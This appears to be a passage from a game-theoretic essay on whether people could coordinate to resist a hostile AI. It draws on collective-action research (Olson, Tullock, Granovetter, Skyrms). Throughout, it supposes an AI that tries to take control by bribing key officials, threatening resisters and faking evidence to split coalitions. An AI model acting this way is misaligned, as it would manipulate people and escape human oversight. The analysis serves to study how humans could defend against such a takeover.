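If the payoffs depend on the number of resisters rather than their share of the group, and the group has only 31 people, the curves stop before they cross. Even if all 30 others resist, siding brings 2.6 and resisting 2.4, so siding is dominant. But everyone gets 2.4 if all resist and only 2 if all side, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling described the many-person prisoner's dilemma as a "truncated dual equilibrium", a stag hunt with too few people for the curves to cross. Finding more potential resisters could turn it back into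 a stag hunt, but not if success depended on the share of people resisting, because each newcomer would also raise the number needed.

A milder form of resistance might also lead people to full resistance. Schelling described a third choice that helps others as much as full participation does but is better for the person choosing it when few people take part. People choose it first, and once enough have done so, full participation becomes the better choice. Refusing to repair the AI's computers might lead to people shutting them down in this way, though in practice the milder act would probably help others less.

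### How the odds rise with the number of resisters

The shape of the curves depends largely on how much each additional resister improves the odds. Social scientists call the relation between contributions and results the production function. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, illustrate it with residents who phone city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, returns decelerate, meaning that each call adds less than the one before. The first call brings the chance of a repair to 40%, the second to 70%, the third to 80% and the sixth to 90%. In a poor area with little political influence, returns accelerate. There, 20 calls bring the chance to only 1% and 40 to 10%, but 60 bring it to 90%.

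The first people to act take on the start-up burden when returns accelerate, and make it worthwhile for others to follow. When returns decelerate, the first to act provide most of the benefit, and others can enjoy it without doing anything.

The success chances q0, q1 and q2 in the earlier two-group cases are a production function with three points. In the stag hunt case, the first group to resist adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 70. In chicken, the first adds 70 and the second 10. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn turned this pattern into a general result. Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes either the shape of the production function or the value of the good compared with the cost of contributing. This yields five games:

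| Heckathorn's name | Order of payoffs | What people face |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | T > R > P > S | Siding is dominant, but all prefer resisting together |
| **Assurance game** (stag hunt) | R > T > P > S | Each resists if sure that the others will |
| **Chicken** | T > R > S > P | Each would resist alone but would rather leave it to others |
| **Privileged game** | R > T > S > P | Resisting is dominant |
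| **Altruist's dilemma** (deadlock) | T > P > R > S | Siding is dominant, and all prefer siding together |

In an altruist's dilemma, people who try to please one another can all end up worse off. Heckathorn's relatives, for example, decided that they were all spending too much on one another's holiday presents. Each gift pleased the person who received it, but together the gifts cost more than they were worth.

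A small example reproduces all five games. Two people can each contribute 1 towards something worth v to each of them if both contribute. If only one contributes, each person gets a fraction a of that value. The payoffs are then R = v − 1, T = av, S = av − 1 and P = 0. If the other person contributes, a person does better by contributing too when (1 − a)v is greater than 1, and contributing alone is better than neither contributing when av is greater than 1.

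Suppose the first contribution provides a fifth of the value, so that returns accelerate. The game is an altruist's dilemma if v is below 1, a prisoner's dilemma between 1 and 1.25, a stag hunt between 1.25 and 5, and a privileged game above 5. If the first contribution provides four fifths, the boundaries stay the same but chicken replaces the stag hunt. If each contribution provides half, the game is a prisoner's dilemma between 1 and 2 and a privileged game above 2. The prisoner's dilemma therefore covers a limited range of values, which is narrower when returns are far from constant. Oliver and Marwell also read Heckathorn's result this way in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*

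Each additional person who resists the AI adds more than the one before in the earlier example of the shared computers, and less than the one before in the example of the electricity supply. Economists usually assume an S-shaped production function, in which the amount each person adds first rises and then falls. With that shape, people would first struggle to gather enough resisters and then struggle to keep them once the job looked nearly done.

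### Sixty out of a hundred

The steepest possible S-shaped curve is a threshold. Suppose 100 people can stop the AI if at least 60 of them resist, and stopping it is worth 10 to each of the 100, whether or not they resisted. Each person who resists loses 1, which includes the reward the AI would have given them.

| Number of others who resist | Payoff to resisting | Payoff to siding with the AI |
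|---|---|---|
| **58 or fewer** | −1 | 0 |
| **Exactly 59** | 9 | 0 |
| **60 or more** | 9 | 10 |

If 58 or fewer others resist, one more person can't change the result and only loses by trying. If exactly 59 do, that person decides the outcome and gains 9 by resisting. If 60 or more do, the AI loses anyway, and the person does better by taking its reward. The curves therefore cross twice. Schelling used the same shape for a committee meeting that needs a quorum, which isn't worth attending if too few others will come or if plenty will.

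Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, analyses this as the voting game. It has an equilibrium in which nobody resists and about 1.4 × 10²⁸ in which exactly 60 of the 100 people do, one for each way of choosing the 60. Below the threshold, people face a stag hunt, because each is willing to resist only if enough others will. Above it, they face chicken, because everyone would like to be one of the 40 who don't resist. If one resister were enough, the game would be the volunteer's dilemma, a form of chicken, and if all 100 were needed, it would be an assurance game.

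One way to deal with both problems is to name 60 people in advance. Each person then knows that the plan fails without them, so the 60 are in a stag hunt with one another. But if each has a 1% chance of failing to act by accident, all 60 will act only 55% of the time.

Naming a few spare resisters makes success more likely but gives each person less reason to act. With two spares, the chance of success rises to about 98%, but the chance that any one member's help is decisive falls to 10.1%. The expected benefit of helping is then 1.01, barely above the cost of 1. With three spares, the chance of being decisive falls to 2%, so members do better by staying away.

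The game becomes a pure stag hunt if resisters get a benefit that the others don't, provided it is larger than the cost of resisting. Suppose each resister receives an extra 2 if the AI is stopped, such as public honour or a say in what happens next. When 60 or more others resist, resisting is now worth 11 and siding with the AI is worth 10. Either nobody resists or all 100 do, and having more resisters than necessary no longer weakens anyone's incentive. A penalty on those who helped the AI would have the same effect. Rousseau's hunters didn't need such an arrangement, because a man who ran after the hare got no share of the deer. People who help an AI do share in the benefits of its defeat, so resistance is less like a stag hunt than it may appear.

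### One person among a million

In a large population, almost nobody will be the person who makes the difference. The economists Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study a group of n people in which k must contribute. If each contributes with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that one person's contribution is decisive is the chance that exactly k − 1 of the n − 1 others contribute:

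C(n − 1, k − 1) · p^(k − 1) · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 people from n − 1. Contributing is worthwhile if this chance times the benefit exceeds the cost. With 100 people and 60 needed, the chance is 1.3% if each of the others has a 50% chance of resisting. It peaks at about 8%, when p is just under 60%. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, it would have to be more than 10%. So if everyone behaves alike and nobody knows who else will resist, the only equilibrium is for nobody to resist.

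With a million people and 600,000 resisters needed, the chance that one person's choice decides the outcome is at best about 1 in 1,200. If each person's probability of resisting is 61% instead of 60%, that chance is practically zero. The game is for practical purposes a prisoner's dilemma, because siding with the AI gives a person a higher payoff unless exactly 599,999 others resist, yet everyone would get 9 instead of 0 if they all resisted.

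Enlarging the group lowers the chance of success less if the number of resisters needed stays small. Suppose two resisters are enough and the cost of resisting is a fifth of the benefit. In the best equilibrium where everyone acts alike, Nöldeke and Peña's formulas give a 91% chance of success for four people and 79% for ten. The chance keeps falling as the group grows but never drops below 72%. If the number needed rises in proportion to the group, however, no equilibrium where everyone acts alike includes resistance beyond a certain group size.

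The problem would remain if the odds of stopping the AI rose gradually with resistance instead of jumping at a threshold. The first term in the earlier payoff model was a person's effect on those odds times the value of stopping the AI, which is close to zero with a million people. That leaves the reward a resister gives up and the loss they suffer if the AI wins. With the earlier values of 2 and 4, siding with the AI is better by 6 times the chance that it wins, which is 3 at even odds and 0.6 if the AI has a 10% chance. The advantage shrinks as resistance grows, but siding stays better as long as the AI has any chance of winning. A penalty of 1 for helping an AI that loses would make resisting better once the chance of stopping it exceeded 6/7, or about 86%. If mass resistance could reach those odds, the population would be in a stag hunt.

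Concern for other people can also restore the incentive, because the number who benefit grows with the population. Suppose someone in a population of one million considers every possible number of other resisters equally likely. Their chance of being decisive is one in a million, so a benefit of 10 gives a selfish person almost no reason to resist. But if they value everyone else's benefit at a fifth of their own, stopping the AI is worth about 2 million to them. A one-in-a-million chance of that is worth 2, twice what they lose by resisting. The argument depends on this uncertainty, so someone confident that far too few will resist has no such reason to join.

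Chicken can also turn into a prisoner's dilemma when a larger group makes the job more expensive. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes two fishermen whose incomes will each fall from 10 to 2 if foreign trawlers enter their waters. Lobbying the government to keep the trawlers out costs 4 in total, so either fisherman would pay for it alone if the other refused. The chapter then considers a group in which the total cost rises with the number of members while each member's benefit stays the same. Once the cost exceeds one member's benefit (8 in the fishermen's case), nobody will act alone, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

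The economist Mancur Olson concluded in 1965 that large groups generally fail to act in their common interest unless members get private rewards or penalties. Oliver and Marwell accept that a self-interested person won't make a contribution too small to notice, but they argue that some members of a large group can make a noticeable one. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira give the example of 1,000 homes that would each lose $20,000 in value if the local school closed. A lawyer could save the school for $100,000. No ordinary homeowner would pay that alone, but a developer with 50 unsold houses would lose $1 million if the school closed, so paying the whole bill would be worthwhile. Similarly, a company that runs a tenth of the world's data centres would have far more effect on an AI than one of the company's employees would.

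Organisations can change the game by deciding for their members. Schelling showed that when two equal coalitions each act as a bloc, a many-person prisoner's dilemma can remain one or become a stag hunt, chicken or a game in which resisting is dominant. Suppose two organisations have 50 members each and 60 resisters are needed. Neither can succeed alone but both can succeed together, so they are in a stag hunt, even though their members would have little reason to resist if they acted separately. If 40 resisters were enough, either organisation could succeed alone, and the game would be close to chicken. Two-group games are therefore still useful for governments and large firms. But they describe the whole population only if leaders can get their members to act, which may take enforcement inside each organisation.

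### When people face different games

So far, everyone in the group has had the same payoffs. Real people differ in what they fear, what the AI could offer them and how much they care about other people, so some may be in a prisoner's dilemma while others are in a stag hunt or chicken.

With two players, a person with prisoner's dilemma payoffs sides with the AI whatever the other player does. A partner who knows this will side with the AI too if they have stag hunt payoffs, but will resist alone if they have chicken payoffs. The FAO chapter gives an example of the chicken case, in which a rich and a poor person share a natural resource. The poor person is too poor to use it sparingly, so the rich person conserves it alone. This is the only equilibrium, with a payoff of 5 for the poor person and 13 for the rich one.

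In larger groups, people with different payoffs can depend on one another in less obvious ways. Suppose that 30 people out of 100 never resist. Another 20 have chicken payoffs and resist as long as fewer than 40 others do. The remaining 50 have stag hunt payoffs and join once they see 20 others resisting. The 20 start resisting, and the 50, who would not have started without them, join in. The 20 then drop out because they no longer seem to be needed, while the 50 continue because each still sees 49 others resisting. If stopping the AI took 60 people, the resistance would then be ten people short.

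In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied groups in which everyone is willing to join in at some point, but people differ in how many others must act first. He called that number or share of others a person's threshold. In the best-known example, 100 people stand in a square where a riot could start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting.

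If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to follow a single rioter, and the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet the first produces 100 rioters and the second produces one. Resistance to an AI could fail in the same way. The AI might not have to win over most people if it could make one early resister a little more cautious. An observer who saw the resistance fail might wrongly conclude that hardly anyone had been willing to resist.

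This example depends on a perfectly even spread of thresholds, but Granovetter found similar jumps with more natural spreads. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the number of rioters depends on the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds differ. As the standard deviation rises to roughly 12.2, the number of rioters climbs gradually to about six. Just above that value, it jumps to nearly 100. Chance also affects whether a riot starts and spreads. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. In 37% of these crowds nobody is willing to start, and in another 14% one person starts but nobody follows.

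Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone can see how many others have acted. People deciding whether to resist an AI may not know who has secretly accepted its offers or who is quietly refusing them. They would then act on their beliefs about others, and a false belief that hardly anyone was resisting could stop a cascade that their thresholds would otherwise have allowed.

Later simulations suggest that cascades are less fragile than the 100-person example implies. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaced Granovetter's strict thresholds with probabilities, so people usually follow their thresholds but sometimes join too early or hold back too long. In one version, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees a single rioter has a 45% chance of joining in the next round, so having nobody with a threshold of 1 is unlikely to stop the cascade for long.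 This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability. Random early joiners could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first, and did so more readily in larger groups.

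## The prisoner's dilemma: siding with the AI pays whatever others do

Everyone in Granovetter's crowds would join in once enough others had. In a prisoner's dilemma, nobody has such a threshold for resisting, because each person does better by siding with the AI however many others resist.

### When siding is the better choice

A prisoner's dilemma tends to arise when one person's choice has little effect on whether people stop the AI, the AI rewards only those who help it, and everyone, including its helpers, benefits if it loses.

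"Little effect" means little compared with what a player gives up. In the earlier two-group case, R is 4.4, T is 4.8, P is 2 and S is 0.9. The second group to resist improves the odds a good deal, but most of the benefit goes to the other group. If B is already resisting, A loses 0.4 by joining in and B gains 3.5. If B is siding with the AI, A loses 1.1 by resisting and B gains 2.8.

### Olson and Tullock

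In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) challenged the common assumption that groups pursue their shared interests much as individuals pursue their own. He argued that large groups need private rewards or penalties to do so, even if all their members agree on the goal and on how to reach it. So everyone could agree that an AI had to be stopped, and on a plan for stopping it, and still not carry out the plan.

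Olson called these private rewards and penalties selective incentives. Trade unions, for instance, win better wages for all workers, whether or not they pay dues. To give workers a reason to join, unions have also offered members sickness and unemployment benefits and barred non-members from some jobs, as Taylor (1987) notes in *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'*.

Taylor finds three arguments in Olson's book for why larger groups do worse at providing a common good. Each member gets a smaller net benefit from the good, organising is harder, and it is less likely that anyone would provide the good alone or that members would notice one another's contributions. The first argument works best for goods that people use up, such as a shared pasture. It has little force here, because safety from a hostile AI is worth just as much to one person when others have it too, but the other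 two arguments apply.

Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, extended Olson's reasoning to uprisings. In Tullock's model, a person can do nothing, join the rebels or help the government put them down. These choices roughly correspond to staying out, resisting and siding with the AI. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, simplify the model to the first two choices. As in the earlier threshold example, joining is worthwhile only if the chance that one's joining decides the outcome, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the expected loss from joining.

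In a large population that chance is close to zero, so the value of success has almost no effect on the decision. The decision depends instead on the rewards and punishments from each side, the risk of injury and, as Tullock allowed, the fun of taking part. If this is right, convincing selfish people that an AI takeover would be a catastrophe would barely make them more likely to resist it. In *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, Apolte (2015) considers the most robust part of Tullock's work to be the conclusion that how badly a ruler treats people does not predict how likely they are to overthrow that ruler.

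Tullock concluded that dictators have more to fear from a few high officials than from the public, because those officials can affect the outcome and expect to gain from it personally. By the same reasoning, an AI's bribes would be most effective if offered to the few people who control armies, power grids and data centres, whom the resistance would also need.

The dilemma is in one respect worse than the one Olson described, because the AI offers selective incentives of its own. A worker who doesn't join a union only saves the dues, whereas the AI pays people to work against the common good. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that Olson's solution requires somebody to first form an organisation to hand out the incentives, which is itself a collective action problem. People trying to outbid the AI would face this problem, but a single AI with its own money wouldn't.

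### People who rebel anyway

However, revolutions do happen, sometimes with enormous crowds. Wintrobe (2003), in *Rational Revolutions*, points out that many ordinary people took part in the French Revolution and the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, and that nobody seems to think they all received private rewards. Many writers have concluded that people also act from duty, morality or social norms.

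Tullock's defenders can still explain a good deal. *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution* (Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton, 2023) explains the October Revolution by what individuals stood to gain or lose. Courtois and colleagues describe Samuel Popkin's 1979 study of Vietnam, where political and religious organisations helped peasants in court or got their rents reduced, but only if the peasants joined. Peasants in two hungry provinces revolted in 1930 and 1931. A worse famine there at the turn of the century had killed thirty thousand people without causing widespread protest. Popkin attributed the difference to the more than three hundred Communists who were in the area by 1930 to organise a revolt.

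But private gain doesn't fully explain even these cases. In January 1917, Lenin told young workers in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution. Courtois and colleagues take this as a sign that he didn't expect a personal reward, although a speech meant to inspire young people is weak evidence of his motives. They also report that the Viet Minh won support by running literacy classes and returning communal land to villages, which benefited whole communities.

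Surveys give more direct evidence. In *Rational Choice and Rebellious Collective Action*, Muller and Opp (1986) argued that ordinary citizens can rebel because they want the public good itself, and supported this with surveys in New York City and Hamburg. In *Rational choice and the dynamics of collective political action*, Finkel and Muller (1998) used repeated surveys of the same people in Germany and found that people were more likely to protest if they wanted the public good and thought taking part was important. Money and social pressure had little influence.

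In *Rebellious Collective Action Revisited* (Klosko, Muller and Opp, 1987), an exchange with Muller and Opp, George Klosko objected that this isn't a rational-choice explanation. That is a good objection if protesters overestimate their own influence, as the East Germans who demonstrated in Leipzig in 1989 may have. But for predicting whether people will resist an AI, whether they keep believing in their influence matters more than whether that belief is rational. They might stop believing in it, because the AI could truthfully tell them that their individual efforts would make no difference.

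Moral motives could be harder to undermine. Leslie Anderson studied three villages in Nicaragua and three in Costa Rica and found that both economic and moral concerns affected whether peasants took political action, with stronger statistical support for the moral concerns. Elisabeth Wood found that some Salvadoran peasants joined or supported rebels out of outrage and to assert their dignity, and that they valued doing so whether or not the rebellion succeeded.

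A motive like that has the same effect as shame at helping the AI. In the two-group case, a group resists alone once its shame exceeds 1.1, so the dilemma may not hold for everyone. But attending a demonstration in Hamburg was probably much less dangerous than resisting a powerful AI would be, and we can't assume that most people's principles would outweigh the risk.

### Why reassurance doesn't work

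If A thinks that B will resist with probability p, siding with the AI is better for A by 1.1 − 0.7p. This advantage shrinks from 1.1 if A is certain that B won't resist to 0.4 if A is certain that B will, so A does better by siding with the AI whatever A expects B to do.

Taylor observes that without a state or some other form of coercion, people have no more incentive to keep an agreement to restrain themselves than they had to restrain themselves before making it. Taylor's example is the International Whaling Commission, which seventeen countries set up after the Second World War without giving it any power to enforce its rules. In the 1950s and 1960s, whalers nearly wiped out blue and fin whales even though they knew they were killing far more than could be replaced. The member countries often refused to adopt the quotas that biologists recommended, and some broke the limits they did adopt.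 A treaty to refuse an AI's offers could fail in the same way, especially since a secret deal with an AI would be easier to hide than whaling.

Some theorists think most supposed prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts, where reassurance works. In a real prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is not enough, and somebody has to change the payoffs.

### Penalties before and after the outcome

Suppose people announce that if they defeat the AI, they will punish everyone who helped it. In the two-group case, a group that sides with the AI while the other resists has a 35% chance of being on the losing side, so a penalty of e lowers T by 0.35e. If e is above about 1.14, T is less than R, and each group would rather resist if the other does.

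But the penalty doesn't change P, the payoff when both groups side with the AI, because the AI is then certain to win and nobody will be left to punish them. If the other group sides with the AI, siding is still worth 2 and resisting alone is still worth 0.9. The penalty has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which everyone siding with the AI remains an equilibrium however large the penalty is. Even if the AI had a 5% chance of failing by itself, the penalty e would have to exceed 30 to make a group resist alone, which is three times what stopping the AI is worth to that group, and the people who were supposed to impose the penalty would have sided with the AI too.

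A larger penalty makes resisting less risky. If A thinks B is equally likely to resist or side with the AI, A still does better by siding with the AI when the penalty is 2 (3.05 against 2.65), but slightly better by resisting when it is 5 (2.65 against 2.53). So a penalty after the outcome works best together with reassurance, which was useless before the penalty changed the game.

Penalties can also be too harsh. If e is above 8, a group that has already sided with the AI gets 2 if the AI wins and less than 2 otherwise, so it has every reason to help the AI as much as it can. An amnesty for helpers who change sides early enough would avoid this, but a generous one would also make it safer to accept the AI's offer in the first place.

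An immediate penalty on helpers, imposed whoever eventually wins, lowers both T and P by its full amount. Here, a penalty of 0.4 is enough to create a stag hunt, and anything above 1.1 makes resisting dominant. People could also promise to reward resisters after a victory. Unlike a penalty on helpers after a victory, this raises the payoff to resisting alone, because a lone resister has a 35% chance of winning and collecting the reward.

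| Measure | Creates a stag hunt above | Makes resisting dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty on helpers if the AI loses** | 1.14 | Never |
| **Reward for resisters if the AI loses** | 0.67 | 3.14 |
| **Immediate penalty on helpers** | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The same distinction appears in research on revolutions. Apolte notes that a government can punish rebels only if it stays in power, so the expected punishment falls as more people are expected to rebel. According to Wintrobe's summary of his work on the American civil rights movement, Dennis Chong argued that people enjoy having been part of a successful movement, and that this turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The peasants Wood studied valued resistance even if it failed, which works more like an immediate penalty for not resisting.

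Immediate penalties work only if somebody can impose them while the struggle is still going on. If B is the only one who can punish A, and B has also sided with the AI, A has nothing to fear. The penalty then lowers T but not P, and the game is again at best a stag hunt. Two companies could avoid this by leaving a large deposit with a third party, which would confiscate it from any company that helped the AI. But they would have to do so before the AI could corrupt the third party as well.

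US lawmakers proposed something close to an immediate penalty in July 2026. Their bill would require AI companies to maintain the technical means to shut their models down and let regulators order them to use it, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Representative Ted Lieu's office. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. This would make it more expensive for a company to keep a dangerous AI running in return for a reward. But even a full year of maximum fines would total $7.3 billion, and an AI might offer more. Because the bill applies to companies, it also wouldn't deter a foreign government from making a deal.

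### Who would punish the AI's helpers?

If a penalty is added to the payoff table, someone has to carry it out. Suppose ten governments have defeated an AI and are considering sanctions against a country that helped it. Each government that joins the sanctions loses 1 but, by deterring future betrayals, gives a benefit of 0.3 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten join, each gains 2 overall. But each would be 0.7 better off leaving the sanctions to the others, so punishing the helper is another prisoner's dilemma. If the governments expect no further AI to threaten them, they have even less reason to punish anyone, and a country that foresees this won't take the threat of sanctions seriously.

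Rewards would not solve this problem. The sociologist Pamela Oliver points out in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980) that rewards and punishments affect their recipients in similar ways but have very different costs for whoever supplies them. A threat that works costs little because few people have to be punished, whereas a reward that works has to be paid to everyone who earned it. But a threat that fails can be very expensive. If half the population has helped the AI, punishing them all may be impossible.

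Within a country, much of the problem has already been solved, because taxes pay for police and courts and enforcement doesn't depend on volunteers. Thomas Hobbes justified the state in roughly this way, arguing that people would want peace but wouldn't restrain themselves without a government to enforce it. A government resisting an AI can therefore deter its own citizens and companies from helping it. This works only while its officials remain loyal, and Tullock's argument implies that the AI would approach them first. No comparable authority exists to deter countries from helping the AI.

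Harsh enforcement may also provoke people. Wintrobe reviews research on how repression affects protest, which gives mixed results. Under the Shah of Iran, repression reduced protest at first but increased it later. Studies of the West Bank and South Africa found that severe repression reduced collective action, while milder repression increased it. These studies cover people resisting those in power, so they apply most directly to an AI's threats against resisters. But a government that punished many people suspected of helping the AI could also make enemies of some who might otherwise have stayed out.

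### When the AI makes more than one offer

If the same groups face the choice repeatedly, they can enforce cooperation themselves. Suppose A and B both resist in every round, but if either sides with the AI, the other will side with the AI in every later round. This strategy is called permanent retaliation, or the grim trigger. A group that betrays the other gains T − R, or 0.4, in that round and loses R − P, or 2.4, in each later round.

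Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the group cares about the future. Let d be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the current one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The later losses are then worth 2.4 × d/(1 − d), and the groups can sustain joint resistance if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.4/2.8 ≈ 0.14

This condition is easy to meet, since most governments and companies value next year at much more than 14% of this one. Taylor notes that Hobbes in effect considered only a single round, whereas David Hume considered how people discount future benefits. Even repeated rounds don't guarantee that the groups will resist, because if each expects the other to side with the AI in every round, neither gains by resisting.

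The calculation also assumes that betrayals are always noticed. If B detects a secret deal only a quarter of the time, d must be at least 0.4. In a crowd of a million, nobody would notice a single betrayal or change the outcome by retaliating, so this remedy is better suited to a handful of governments or companies.

A more serious difficulty is that there may not be another round. The weight d has to include the chance that the game continues, so if a group thinks there is only a 10% chance of another round, d can't be above 0.1, and the threat of retaliation isn't enough. A decisive struggle has no next round whichever side wins, because a victorious AI no longer needs anyone's help and a defeated one has nothing to offer. If everyone knows which attempt will be the last, they will side with the AI in that one. The threat to stop cooperating then can't deter anyone in the round before,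 so they will side with the AI in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

If people don't know which attempt is the last, they may keep cooperating with each other. Retaliation might work while the AI is making a series of small requests, such as for computing power or network access, but stop working once it makes an open bid for control. Countries could also retaliate in other ways, such as refusing to trade with a country that had helped the AI. But they could do so over the long term only if humans won, so this would have the same limits as other penalties imposed after the outcome.

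Retaliating by siding with the AI also works against the goal of defending humanity, because it gives the AI another ally. A false accusation could trigger this retaliation as easily as a real betrayal, and an AI that understood the arrangement could try to fake evidence that one group had broken it. The groups could reduce this risk by checking accusations together and retaliating only for a limited time, but a milder threat would deter less.

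### When everyone prefers to side with the AI

Neither trust nor retaliation helps in a deadlock. In the earlier example, where the AI offers a reward of 8, R is 7.2, T is 8.2, P is 8 and S is −2.6. Reassurance fails for the same reason as in the prisoner's dilemma. B can't threaten to punish A by siding with the AI for ever after, because both groups prefer both siding with it to both resisting. The formula for permanent retaliation requires a group to give the next round at least 1/0.2, or 5, times the weight of the current one, but d must be between 0 and 1.

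A penalty after a human victory is almost as useless. With only one group resisting, the AI loses 10% of the time, so the penalty would have to be above 10 for either group to join the other in resisting. Even then, they would prefer to side with the AI together. An immediate penalty works much better, since anything above 1 turns this deadlock into a stag hunt. Someone outside the game would have to impose it. A government could do this to two companies, and voters or courts might be able to do it to leaders the AI had bribed.

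The game would also become a stag hunt if people found a better way to shut the AI down, so that resisting together succeeded 90% of the time instead of 80%. The same would happen if stopping the AI were worth 12 to each group instead of 10, perhaps because they had agreed to share the benefits of safer AI afterwards. Protecting resisters from the AI's revenge would not be enough. Even if c fell from 4 to 0, resisting together would be worth 8, the same as siding together, and each group would still side with the AI if the other resisted.

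If the AI's promises are false, the easiest change to make may be to give the groups evidence that it would break them. If the promises are true, the people who would suffer from the groups' choice may be outside the game, such as citizens whose leaders have been promised safety only for themselves. Those citizens would need to take the decision away from their leaders or give the leaders something to lose.

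## The stag hunt: people resist if they expect others to

In a stag hunt, unlike in a deadlock, two groups want to resist together. Each would do its part if it could count on the other, but the risk of being left to resist alone stops them.

The stag hunt fits when nearly everyone must resist to stop the AI, and when people would rather share a victory than take the AI's reward while others resist. Both conditions hold in the earlier case where each group hosts half of the AI's computers. Each group gets 7.2 if both resist (R), 2.8 if it sides with the AI while the other resists (T), 2 if both side with the AI (P), and −2.6 if it resists alone (S).

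### How much confidence it takes

Suppose A thinks B will resist with probability p. Resisting is then worth pR + (1 − p)S to A, and siding with the AI is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Resisting is the better choice if p is above

(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

which we can call the required confidence. P − S is what A loses by resisting if B lets it down, and R − T is what A gains by resisting if B resists too. Here the possible loss is 4.6 and the possible gain is 4.4, so A has to be 4.6/9, or about 51%, sure of B. Skyrms's hunters stood to lose 3 and gain only 1, so they had to be 75% sure of each other.

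An AI can raise the required confidence by threatening resisters. The table shows how this confidence depends on c, the loss that the AI inflicts on them, if everything else stays the same.

| Loss to resisters if the AI wins (c) | R | S | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 7.8 | 0.1 | 28% |
| **4** | 7.2 | −2.6 | 51% |
| **6** | 6.8 | −4.4 | 62% |
| **10** | 6.0 | −8.0 | 76% |

If each group is 55% sure that the other will resist, both will resist when the loss is 4 and neither will when it is 6. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, and would remain one until the loss reached 26. So a threat can prevent resistance even though both groups still want to resist together. Increasing the reward from 2 to 3 also raises the required confidence to 62%. Protecting resisters lowers the required confidence, which can be enough to get both groups to resist in a stag hunt, though it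 would not have solved the deadlock.

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the safer of the two equilibria risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two choices, it is the equilibrium whose choice is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either. Siding with the AI is therefore risk-dominant when the required confidence is above 50%, and resisting is when it is below. At 51%, siding is barely risk-dominant, although resisting together is worth more than three times as much to both groups.

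Trust is harder in larger groups. David Hume wrote that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not, and Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt in which everyone has to take part. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but if even one person doesn't resist, those who do are no better off than someone resisting alone. A person who needs to be 51% sure that ten others will all resist must then be about 93.5% sure of each, if they decide independently. With a hundred others, the figure rises to 99.3%.

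### Knowing that others know

A will resist if it expects B to resist, but B will resist only if it expects A to. So A has to consider what B believes about A, and learning that B is willing to resist if A does may not be enough to persuade A to resist.

Suppose two governments, A and B, would each resist the AI if it trusted the other to resist too. Each government's spies discover that the other is willing, but neither government knows what the other has found out. B thinks A still doubts B's willingness, so it expects A to side with the AI and does so itself. A reasons the same way about B, so both side with the AI even though each knows the other is willing to resist.

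A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The governments can both resist without common knowledge, but each has to be at least 51% sure that the other will resist and think that the other is probably just as sure in return.

This is why public signals can do more than private ones. Suppose both governments will side with the AI unless they learn of a way to shut it down. A scientist finds one and writes to each government privately, and each letter has a 50% chance of getting past the AI. A government that receives its letter thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has received one too. This is just short of the 51% it needs to resist, so it sides with the AI even though it knows how to shut the AI down. If each letter had a 60% chance of arriving, two informed governments could both resist, unless the AI had raised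 the loss to 6. A broadcast that each government saw the other watching would make resistance possible in either case.

Advertisers seem to understand this. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) describes a study by Michael Chwe of television advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. Viewers know that a huge audience is watching with them, and advertisers pay more per viewer to reach that audience. Chwe found that the advertisers who pay this premium sell products that people want partly because others have them, such as Macintosh computers or beer, rather than products like batteries. By the same logic, a government's public pledge to resist should reassure its allies more than private letters to each of them. However, an AI could also display its strength publicly, so that everyone would know that everyone else had seen it.

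Once everybody is siding with the AI, a few people who change their minds separately will only hurt themselves. Skyrms describes a model in which the group can escape this situation. A central figure called the Huntsman deals with each of the others in turn, and they base their next move on what their partners did last. The Huntsman changes his strategy less often than they do. If he switches from hare to stag, everyone will probably be hunting stag within two rounds. A powerful state or company that publicly began to resist might have a similar effect on those who depend on it. But the Huntsman can also lead everyone from stag to hare, so an AI would have good reason to win over such a state or company.

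Skyrms and Robin Pemantle also studied what happens when people can choose their partners. Deer hunters learn to hunt with other deer hunters and do well. If people occasionally copy whoever is doing best, the hare hunters gradually convert, as long as people change partners faster than they change strategies. This result would favour starting with a small coalition of groups that already trust each other. But the process takes many small hunts, and people facing an AI may get only a few large ones.

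### Why a promise might prove nothing

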